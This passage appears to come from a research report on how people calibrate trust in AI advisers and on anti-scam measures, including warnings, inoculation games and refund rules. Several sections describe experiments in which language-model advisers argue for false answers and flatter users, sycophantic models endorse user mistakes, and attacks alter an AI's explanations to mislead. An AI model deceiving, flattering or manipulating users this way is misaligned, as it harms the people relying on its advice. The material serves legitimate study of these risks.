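Both end up agreeing with the AI on 80 questions out of 100, but Ben's choices about when to switch were no better than coin tosses. If he trusted the AI more and switched 15 times out of 20 in each case, his relative AI reliance would rise to 75% and his relative self-reliance would fall to 25%. He would still get 20 disputed questions right, because he would be switching more often without being any better at telling when the AI is right.

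Discernment matters less when the AI is very accurate. Anna gets 90% of disputed questions right however often the AI is right, while someone who always defers to the AI is right as often as it is. If the AI were right in 95% of disagreements, always deferring would work better than Anna's judgment, but it would leave the person defenceless if anyone tampered with the AI.

### Trust in an assistant and acceptance of its errors

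People who say they trust an AI follow it more. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation, so it explained about 18% of the variation. Participants who trusted the AI less were more likely to use the underlying evidence. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They asked doctors to diagnose 30 imaginary patients with help from a simulated AI. After each case the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Both differences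 are what we would expect if trust shifted the doctors' threshold for accepting the AI's advice.

The AI also displayed an accurate confidence figure for each diagnosis. Doctors still accepted more of its errors when their trust in it was high. But this trust was a doctor's current opinion of one assistant, based on at most 30 cases, and may have little to do with how trusting the doctor is in general.

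### Learning whether an assistant is reliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments on how such opinions form. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. They then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser, usually a language model, was instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

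The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of them, and agreed with the participant's own answer in two. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback. The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

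| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Participants' view of the final question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | Confident and right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |
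| 4: human | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first two experiments involved 123 and 128 American students. The third, with 420 students, gives the best evidence of feedback's effect because it assigned feedback at random. With feedback, participants followed a previously helpful adviser 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a ten-point advantage for the helpful adviser to a 30-point advantage for the unhelpful one. Even a ten-point advantage for the helpful adviser would be far smaller than the 46-point gap with feedback.

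On the final question in this experiment, the adviser was always wrong, and participants had been 95% confident of the right answer. Among those whose adviser had a helpful record, 67% gave that answer up. Relative self-reliance in this group was only 33%, compared with 79% among those whose adviser had been wrong throughout. Feedback taught participants which adviser to believe but did not teach them to judge its individual answers.

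Participants still followed advisers whose errors they had noticed. In the second experiment, those who received no feedback correctly reported that the unhelpful adviser made more errors than the helpful one, but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, participants who had just seen an adviser make four errors rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it on a question they were unsure about. About 40% would have switched by chance.

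Participants also could not tell why the adviser was wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, although the adviser had been instructed to mislead them. A user who mistakes deception for error might stop asking the adviser about physics but keep asking it about money.

### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment recruited American adults online and used other participants as human advisers. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, decision-makers ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of decision-makers and the humans 50%, so the AI was more persuasive even before it had a track record. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor", but 94% of those who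 talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

The human advisers were not experts, and they often had to defend answers they did not believe on subjects they knew little about. When arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The experiment shows that people rely more on an AI than on a poorly informed stranger, but it does not compare the AI with a doctor or a bank adviser.

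Advisers had only a limited advantage when arguing for a true answer. In the conversations that allow a fair comparison, the AI persuaded 81% of participants when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. The advantage was about one percentage point among participants who were 50% confident of their own answer, and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It appeared only in conversation; when the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, participants were as likely to accept a false one as a true one.

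Confidence therefore offers only limited protection against false advice. Participants felt at least 90% sure of only a fifth of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, and on such questions participants found true and false advice about equally convincing.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers at the start but were no harder to talk out of them. Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, was the trait most clearly linked to resistance. An increase of one standard deviation in this trait was associated with a fall of about four percentage points in the adviser's success rate.

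Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they might think harder if money or health were at stake. The adviser was also trying to win the argument, whereas ordinary assistants usually don't defend their mistakes so persistently.

### Whether people can learn by trusting AI

In Yamagishi's emancipation theory, people who trust strangers become better judges of them through practice. These experiments suggest that practice with AI improves judgment only when people find out about errors. Participants who got feedback quickly learned something about their adviser within five short conversations, while those who didn't learned nothing that affected their decisions.

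The experiments also don't test Yamagishi's argument that trusting people learn things distrustful people never find out, because everyone in the feedback groups learned the right answer, whether or not they had followed the advice. Researchers could test it by revealing the answer only to those who followed the advice, then checking whether people who begin with more trust become better calibrated.

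Unnoticed errors could make people too trusting, the opposite of the excessive wariness that Mercier described. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of questions wrong and its user notices one in five of those errors. After 500 questions she has received 50 wrong answers but knows of only ten, so she estimates its accuracy at 98% instead of 90%, and she grows more confident in that estimate as she keeps using it.

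Voting rules are a practical example, because voters often learn that an answer was wrong too late to do anything about it. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. At that rate, if 100,000 voters each asked one such question and half acted on the answer, about 3,000 would act on misleading advice.

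Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers partly used its developer interface, but the testers said answers on Claude's website were comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

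A separate test in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of chatbot answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could meaningfully mislead. ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so its questions were probably harder than average.

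In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them would discover the error only when it was too late to register. By the next election, the company would probably have replaced the model, so what the voter had learned about its reliability might no longer apply. A voter given a deadline that was too early might never notice. Neither test studied voters, so the number who relied on these answers is unknown.

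A voter can avoid this problem by checking with the election office. This takes a few minutes, and it helps only if the voter trusts the office enough to believe its answer. As with June and her bank, trust in a genuine institution can protect people from a bad adviser.

### Misleading explanations

Most people who consult a chatbot have only its explanation to judge the answer by, and a chatbot can give reasons for a false answer as easily as for a true one. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which explanations affected how often people accepted correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they rejected wrong advice.

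In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied attacks that leave the AI's wrong answer as it is and change only the explanation, for example by hijacking the software that displays it. More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations of right ones.

The misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that scientific references made false claims more convincing to people who trusted science. Participants were more vulnerable on harder questions, and more vulnerable in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Younger people, less educated people and those who already trusted AI were the most susceptible.

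Fan and colleagues measured trust by ratings, so their results reflect what participants believed more than what they would risk. *Show me the evidence* suggests one reason trust in AI might increase the danger. Participants who trusted the AI made more use of its explanations, which an attacker of this kind controls, while those who trusted it less looked at the evidence.

People's trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it, and little on earlier explanations. But their trust gradually fell when they repeatedly caught misleading explanations, and a run of honest ones restored it. This fits the experiments on feedback, where people became warier only after they learned of errors.

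### Flattery

Assistants can also win people over by flattering them. In the four experiments on advisers' records, flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. The AI's odds of persuading someone were 1.55 times as high in conversations that contained flattery, which would raise a success rate of 70% to about 78%. The link was stronger when the flattery came in the AI's first message, before the participant had replied to any of its arguments. However, the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who were already receptive.

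Flattery is not essential to persuasion. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 was still highly persuasive, and it made more misleading statements when defending false answers.

In their experiment on an imaginary flood barrier, Yazan and colleagues assigned praise at random. Greetings, emojis and compliments on participants' questions made no detectable difference to how many participants reversed their decision. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but relied on it more, so scepticism about an assistant does not guarantee caution in using it.

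That assistant did not know what participants had decided, so it could praise their questions but not their opinions. Agreeing with a user's opinions, known as sycophancy, may be more harmful. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which training language models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Making a model sound friendlier can therefore make it less accurate, even if users do not trust it more.

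Standard measures of calibrated reliance miss sycophancy because they count only cases where the person and the assistant disagree. If Anna gives a wrong answer and the assistant confirms it, neither of the rates in the earlier example includes the case. She could score 90% on both while a sycophantic assistant endorsed many of her mistakes. Researchers would also need to record how often people correct an error after the AI has approved it.

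### Designs that improve calibration

Designers have tried to make users more careful without making them reject good advice. The following designs have had mixed results:

| Design | Effect on reliance | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the advice | Affected acceptance of right advice, but not rejection of wrong advice | More to read | *Explain To Decide* |
| Showing the AI's uncertainty | No effect on calibration | Little | Raees and Papangelis |
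| Offering a second opinion | Better calibration | Another opinion to weigh | Raees and Papangelis |
| Forcing a pause | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no fewer right ones rejected | Waiting time | Srinivasan and Thomason |
| Arguing against the advice when trust is high, and for it when trust is low | Up to 38% less misplaced reliance and up to 20% better accuracy | Users must keep reporting their trust | Srinivasan and Thomason |

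The result for stated uncertainty comes from a single study in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Yazan and colleagues cite another study, in which users agreed less with an AI search tool's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person. Lower agreement is an improvement only if users mainly reject the wrong answers, and a chatbot that hedged everything equally would just make people more suspicious.

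In Srinivasan and Thomason's last design, the assistant points out why its own recommendation might be wrong when the user's trust is high, and gives reasons in favour when trust is low. This improved accuracy among doctors and among members of the public answering science questions, though each group had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public. Users also had to rate their trust after every decision, because the researchers could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Few people would put up with that in a chatbot they use all day, and a dishonest operator could use the same ratings to choose the best moment to deceive them.

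Asking people to answer before they see the advice is another way to make them think. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this, mainly because researchers need the first answer to measure reliance. Most experiments have therefore protected all their participants in this way, and may underestimate how much people rely on AI when they ask it without answering first. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people with access to AI checked medical facts less often and performed worse.

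Answering a question before seeing the assistant's answer also takes effort, which many people use an assistant to avoid. Raees and Papangelis note that people weigh this effort against the benefit of being right, and over-rely less when a mistake would have serious consequences. An assistant could prompt users to answer first only for decisions about health or savings, but it would have to recognise those decisions.

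### Generalized trust and over-reliance

None of these experiments tested whether people who trust strangers accept more of an AI's errors. The closest evidence is two earlier studies, cited by Srinivasan and Thomason, in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. Scales of this propensity often measure trust in technology instead of trust in other people, so the result may not apply to trust in strangers.

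A rough calculation suggests that any link with social trust would be small. In the Chinese survey by Huang and colleagues, the correlation between institutional trust and trust in AI was at most 0.28. If trust in AI has a correlation of 0.425 with following its advice, and institutional trust affects reliance only by that route, its own correlation with reliance would be at most about

0.28 × 0.425 ≈ 0.12

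This would explain little more than 1% of the variation in reliance, and some of that reliance would be on good advice. Generalized trust could be even more weakly linked to reliance, judging by the American poll on AI development.

Experiments of the usual size would probably miss a small correlation between social trust and reliance on AI. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.12 would take about 540 people, and detecting 0.05 would take more than 3,000. Researchers could reach these sample sizes with little extra work by adding the "most people can be trusted" question to all their experiments and pooling the results.

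## Trials of warnings, training and other protections

People who learn to reject an AI's wrong answers may start rejecting its right ones too. Measures against fraud and false news can have the same side effect.

### Testing with genuine messages

Employers often test anti-phishing training by sending staff imitation phishing emails and counting the clicks. Fewer clicks could mean that staff have become better at spotting phishing, or that they have stopped opening any links and would miss real invoices. A fair test has to include genuine messages to distinguish between the two.

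In the following example, people judge 100 scams and 100 genuine messages before and after taking one of two imaginary courses. The caution course only makes them more suspicious of all messages, while the skills course makes them better at telling scams from genuine messages.

| | Before | After the caution course | After the skills course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams refused (out of 100) | 50 | 69 | 69 |
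| Genuine messages refused (out of 100) | 16 | 31 | 16 |
| Correct judgments (out of 200) | 134 | 138 | 153 |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In a trial that used only scams, the two courses would appear equally effective. The caution course even slightly increases the number of correct judgments, although it doesn't improve discernment. *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) makes a similar criticism of studies that subtract people's belief in false news from their belief in true news, and recommends statistical methods that separate discernment from the threshold.

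Whether the caution course is worthwhile depends on how common scams are. Suppose, as in the earlier example of phone calls, that falling for one scam is as bad as refusing 50 genuine messages. If 1% of messages are scams, the course stops about two more scams per 1,000 messages but makes people refuse about 150 more genuine ones, so it does more harm than good. If 10% are scams, it stops 19 more and makes people refuse about 135 more genuine messages, so it is worthwhile.

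### Role-playing a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM*, published in April 2026, tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the role of a language model being trained. They predict the next word in a text, imitate examples of good answers, and choose between acceptable answers to earn a higher score. The tutorial also shows them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

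The 274 participants, all American adults, then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third recommended hotels and favoured certain ones. Participants knew that they would not actually pay anything. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). In the control group, 32% agreed to pay the second chatbot. If the average effect applied to that chatbot, the tutorial would reduce this to about 22%.

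Participants who had taken the tutorial were also less likely to go along with the charity and hotel chatbots. According to the paper, the tutorial may have taught general resistance, which could make people ignore good advice as well. The amounts offered show some signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial offered the charity more than the control group did ($72 against $63) and the money-seeking chatbot less ($43 against $61). But only about 15 people in the control group agreed to pay the money-seeking chatbot, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

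It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy by about 0.6 standard deviations, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, and trust did not predict who gave in. Participants may have been on their guard because they had just seen examples of manipulation. In that case the effect might soon wear off, but the experiment did not test participants again later.

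### Fact-checks, tips and news reports

Brief measures against false news have often made people doubt true news too. In 2022, researchers showed mock Facebook posts to 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. The posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news, or news reports about misinformation. Each type came in a standard version and a version redesigned to arouse less general suspicion. Participants then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale.

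| Effect | United States | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that lowered belief in false claims | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Versions that lowered belief in true claims | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Versions that improved discernment | 2 of 6 | None |

None of the versions had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger. The redesigned versions did about as well as the standard ones, perhaps because more than a third of participants did not notice what was distinctive about the posts they saw. In Poland, standard news reports about misinformation made people worse at telling true claims from false ones.

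Both of the American successes were fact-checks. The standard fact-check, which named the politician or news outlet behind a false claim, lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points and in true claims by 0.11. If doubting a true claim is as bad as believing a false one, this fact-check does more good than harm only when more than about 23% of the claims people see are false. For most people, the share is far lower. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later.

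Tips for spotting false news did better in another experiment, in the United States and India. They lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but had a larger effect on the false ones. The gap between belief in mainstream headlines and belief in false ones widened by 26.5% among Americans and by 17.5% in a highly educated Indian sample. However, suspicion alone can widen such a gap a little, as the caution course shows.

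### The dispute over inoculation games

Inoculation, also called prebunking, means showing people weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognise the real thing later. The best-known version is *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. Players learn six manipulation techniques, including impersonation and conspiracy theories, as they try to gain followers by spreading fake news.

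Early trials of the game *Bad News* found that players believed false headlines less after playing, but these trials tested few true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated one of the trials with more true items. Four teams of Canadian students tested 353 people, about half of whom played Tetris instead. Among *Bad News* players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. The results were about eight times as likely if the game had no effect on players' ability to tell true from false as if it had one.

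Two of the critics reanalysed the earlier trials and usually found the same pattern. Seabrooke and colleagues discuss two exceptions. In the original trial, with about 14,000 players, discernment improved by 0.17 standard deviations. But the true headlines were so well known that players had rated them close to the maximum beforehand, which made a fair comparison with the false ones impossible. In a trial with 1,002 people in India, discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier.

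Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian trial with 150 participants and varied which set came first. They found no significant change in discernment or suspicion. With so few participants, they could easily have missed an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations, but probably not one as large as 0.45.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If the false headlines shared some unrealistic giveaway, participants could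 learn to recognise it without becoming better at judging real news, and adding more experiments of the same kind would not fix this.

Other large studies disagree too. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true from false. Media-literacy training had the same result. *Combating misinformation* tested nine well-known measures on 33,233 Americans under identical conditions and found that a wide variety of them improved discernment. Since Simchon and colleagues and their critics both use signal detection theory, the remaining disagreement probably comes from which experiments they include and how realistic the headlines are. *Bad News* on its own probably has at most a small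 effect on discernment, because the independent trials would likely have detected a large one.

### Feedback, rewards and reminders

Games may teach more if players find out which headlines they misjudged. Seabrooke and colleagues list an experiment with 2,558 people in which some played *Bad News* and then practised with feedback, while others only played. Discernment improved by 0.06 standard deviations in the feedback group. Those who only played did not improve and became more suspicious. In a later experiment with 882 people, discernment improved by 0.19 standard deviations and participants became slightly more willing to believe the news. Feedback mainly improved people's ability to recognise true news, which the caution course would weaken.

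These gains are small, and *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* found no significant benefit from feedback across the experiments it combined. It found that paying people for correct answers improved their discernment without making them stricter. This suggests people can often judge better when they have a reason to try. Fraud victims already have a strong financial reason, but fraudsters hurry or frighten them so they have little chance to think.

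In five experiments with 11,759 participants, inoculation training by text or video could remain effective against misinformation for a month (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*). Reminders that strengthened people's memory of the training made the effect last longer. But a longer-lasting effect is useful only if the training improves discernment.

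### Scam education

Trials of scam education also need to test people later, because the immediate effects can be misleading. *ShieldUp!* (2025) evaluated a game that teaches people to recognise online scams. Players judged five scams and five genuine offers before the game, immediately afterwards and 21 days later. The game made them better at identifying scams but, at first, also more reluctant to accept genuine offers. General advice about scams had the same side effect.

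This reluctance had disappeared by the 21-day test. A trial that ended on the first day would therefore have exaggerated the harm to honest businesses, and one without genuine offers would have missed it. Participants also knew that the examples they were judging were part of a test. To find out whether education prevents losses, researchers would need to follow participants for months and count the frauds they fell for.

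### Warnings at the moment of payment

A payment warning doesn't rely on people remembering a lesson, but they may not take it seriously. For *Mental States* (2022), Wen, Xu and colleagues interviewed 17 young fraud victims in China. Nine had seen a warning when they paid. Most skipped it, often because they thought it was a routine notice meant for other people, and two asked the scammer about it.

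The researchers then wrote two more specific warnings and tested them for two months on Alipay, China's largest payment platform. The old warning told users to beware of fraud and listed common scams. The first new warning said that the current payment was very likely to be fraudulent and that the money would be hard to recover. The second described particular tricks and told users to check the order on the official shopping platform before paying. Alipay showed the first to 43,015 randomly chosen users whose payments looked risky and the second to 153,470, while about four million others saw the old warning.

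| Per 10,000 warnings | Old warning | First new warning | Second new warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that went ahead | 24 | 13 | 17 |
| Genuine payments that went ahead | 9,458 | 9,036 | 9,086 |
| Genuine payments stopped per extra fraud prevented | – | 38 | 53 |

The paper gives the fraud rates without a unit, but its statistical tests make sense only if the rates are percentages. If so, the new warnings reduced fraud by 46% and 29%. The paper reports larger reductions of 62.3% and 45.8%, which do not match its rates.

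The earlier standard treated one fraud as being as bad as 50 wrongly refused messages. By that standard, the first new warning was worthwhile and the second fell just short. The standard probably undervalues both warnings, because someone who abandons a genuine payment can make it later, but a fraud victim may never recover the money.

The first new warning probably also improved discernment. Under the signal-detection model, the fall in genuine payments implies how far users' thresholds dropped. If the old warning had stopped half of the attempted frauds, this drop alone would have prevented only about a quarter of the remaining ones. It could explain the whole 46% reduction only if the old warning had already stopped more than 90% of attempted frauds, which seems unlikely for such a general message. The trial did not report how many frauds the old warning had stopped, so the improvement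 in discernment is not certain.

A single warning looked less useful in a simulated phone scam. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people who received one were 0.25 standard deviations more suspicious of the call than people who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment had only 60 participants and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so it gives little reason to think that phone warnings fail.

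Payment warnings can work whether the fraudster is a person or an AI, because the platform checks the payment, not the conversation. But because Alipay cannot see what a fraudster has told the victim on another app, it also has to warn many people who are not being defrauded.

Warnings inside a conversation could be better targeted if software could recognise manipulation. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, disclosures greatly reduced a manipulative chatbot's influence, but the labels came from the chatbot's own record of its tactics, which a dishonest operator would not provide. When the researchers had another AI try to identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. A public version of the tool would therefore label many honest replies as manipulative, and nobody has tested how users would respond to these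 false labels.

### Effects on trust

The experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong is the best evidence on institutional trust. After seeing the posts, participants reported how much they trusted seven groups and institutions, including scientists, journalists and the government. Most of the protective measures had no detectable effect on trust in any of the seven, even where the measures made people doubt true claims. Participants saw only two posts each, so a campaign that repeated its warnings for years might still affect trust.

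Smith and colleagues measured trust in AI before the conversation and again after telling participants that the chatbot had manipulated them. On all measures but one, trust fell by about the same amount among participants who had seen the disclosures and those who had not. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the disclosures. The researchers also asked how much participants trusted other people, but only before the conversation.

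The Alipay trial and *ShieldUp!* measured whether people went ahead with genuine payments or accepted genuine offers, not whether they believed that most people can be trusted. Scam education could plausibly weaken that belief, because negative information about other people lowered generalized trust in the online experiment in China. Researchers could check this by asking the standard trust question before a course and again several months later. To detect a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of people who trust others, they would need about 1,500 people who took the course and 1,500 who did not.

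## Preserving trust or making it more discerning

Governments are running anti-scam campaigns without knowing whether years of warnings would make people less trusting. How much that matters depends on their goal. Officials could try to preserve trust, or teach people to withhold it from those who don't deserve it. They could also make phone lines, payments and AI systems safe enough that people seldom have to decide whom to trust.

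### Trust as a public good

Fraud harms even people who never lose money to it, because each scam gives them a reason to ignore honest callers. Social trust therefore resembles a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they help to maintain it. Fraudsters, like polluters, do not bear most of the damage they cause.

APEC's *Scams, Trust and the Cost of Digital Growth* (2026), an account of a workshop held by the Asia-Pacific economic forum, describes part of this damage. When consumers are unsure whether messages, listings and payment requests are genuine, fewer of them trade online, and small firms without fraud specialists are often the first to withdraw. The account includes no measurements, but one example comes from Singapore, where some older people reportedly cancelled their internet banking after a phishing scam targeted OCBC Bank customers, according to Chew and Soon,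 two researchers at the National University of Singapore. They gave up a useful service to avoid a fraud they might never have encountered. Butler and colleagues' finding that very distrustful people earn less suggests that such missed opportunities together reduce income.

A policy meant above all to protect trust would focus on catching fraudsters and compensating victims, and would avoid campaigns that present strangers as dangerous. This approach is least convincing when honesty is falling. According to Gresham College's lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, trust benefits the person who places it only if it is well placed, and misplaced trust benefits swindlers. If AI makes fraudulent calls more common, reassuring people would keep their beliefs out of date, which is the expensive mistake in Butler's investment model. Caution is also partly a public good, since it discourages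 fraudsters.

### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

The philosopher O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" rather than more trust. In her view, the people who handed their savings to Bernard Madoff trusted too much. *How to trust intelligently* (O'Neill, 2013) adds that trust is well placed when it concerns matters in which the other party is reliable, competent and honest. A customer might therefore trust her bank to look after her savings but not to choose her investments. Trusting the bank also gives her no reason to trust a caller who merely claims to work there.

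In signal detection terms, O'Neill is asking for more discernment, not a lower threshold. She also puts trustworthiness before trust, which gives institutions a role. For example, a police force that never asks for money by phone, and tells everyone so, gives the public an easy way to recognise impostors.

The main objection is that discernment is hard to acquire. *Which comes first*, a BBC column on the same question, concedes that untrustworthy people hide or falsify the evidence, and that there are no guarantees or proofs. Training has had mixed results, and some of it has made people more suspicious without making them more discerning. Woon adds that people may not remember a lesson when a scam reaches them, and that criminals need to succeed only once. He proposes frequent reminders, such as short clips about scams before online videos, and "good friction", deliberate inconvenience that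 makes people think before they pay.

Woon's ideal is a society whose members think critically at all times. Few people could keep that up, and most messages don't require it. Sperber and colleagues compare people judging messages to pedestrians. Pedestrians can get by with loose attention partly because other people keep to predictable paths. Regulators can similarly make calls and payments more predictable, so that people need to watch them less closely.

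### Verified senders and callers

In Singapore, organisations that send text messages under a name instead of a number must register that name. Since 31 January 2023, texts from unregistered senders have carried the label "Likely-SCAM", according to Smart Nation Singapore's *SMS Sender ID Registry (SSIR)*. Recipients therefore no longer have to decide whether a message from "MyBank" looks right.

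IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS*, from Singapore's telecoms regulator, reports that scams by text fell by 64% after the registry opened in March 2022. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The fall took place between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to Commsrisk, so it came before registration was compulsory. Over roughly the same period, texts went from 10% of scam reports to 8%. If texts had also made up 10% of reports in the last quarter of 2021, the two figures would together imply that scam reports of every kind fell by

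1 − (0.36 × 10%) / 8% = 55%

in six months. A more likely explanation is that late 2021 was an unusually bad time for text scams, and that part of the fall was a return to normal.

There is better evidence that a protected sender name stays free of scams. Singapore's government agencies have sent 360 million texts under the single name "gov.sg", and the Singapore Police Force reports no scam texts under that name. But the protection covers only one channel. Criminals posing as couriers now use Apple's iMessage instead, and in August 2026 the authorities extended their anti-scam rules to Apple's and Google's messaging services.

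Voice calls are harder to verify. Singapore's main banks have begun to send a notification through their apps whenever they phone a customer, so a call without one is suspect. The police plan to test a single number prefix for their own calls. Criminals may try to imitate it, and if phone companies could not stop them, the prefix would make police impersonators more convincing. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in the first half of 2026, to 1,631, but the authorities were also blocking suspicious calls and shutting down phone lines, so it is unclear how much verification contributed.

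### Making companies share the loss

Companies have more reason to prevent fraud if they have to pay for it. According to Rahmat Lim's *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, telcos and consumers for phishing scams*, Singapore introduced guidelines for sharing phishing losses on 16 December 2024, which set duties for banks and phone companies and specify when they should pay victims. Under the plan that Malay Mail (2023) described, consumers bear the loss only if both the bank and the phone company have met their obligations.

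The rules apply to unauthorised transactions, such as those a criminal makes with a stolen password. They would not have helped June, who sent the money herself, as victims did in 81% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. Phishing losses fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million a year later, but the rules were in force throughout both periods, so other measures may explain the difference.

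Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the requirement's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year.

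The policy took effect for every British bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no control group. Its best evidence comes from differences between firms. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms with unusually high rates would tend to improve somewhat anyway, but such large falls are hard to attribute to chance.

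Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses from scam payments sent abroad, which the policy does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If displacement caused the whole increase, the policy prevented only £34 million of fraud a year, less than the £44 million to £56 million it costs firms to run. This calculation is pessimistic, since Frontier Economics expects domestic fraud would otherwise have grown, partly because of AI. The two sets of figures also assign scams to different dates.

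### Does reimbursement make people careless?

People who expect a refund have less reason to be careful, a problem insurers call moral hazard. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of reckless behaviour by consumers. Banks can refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3% of claims for this reason in the policy's first 18 months.

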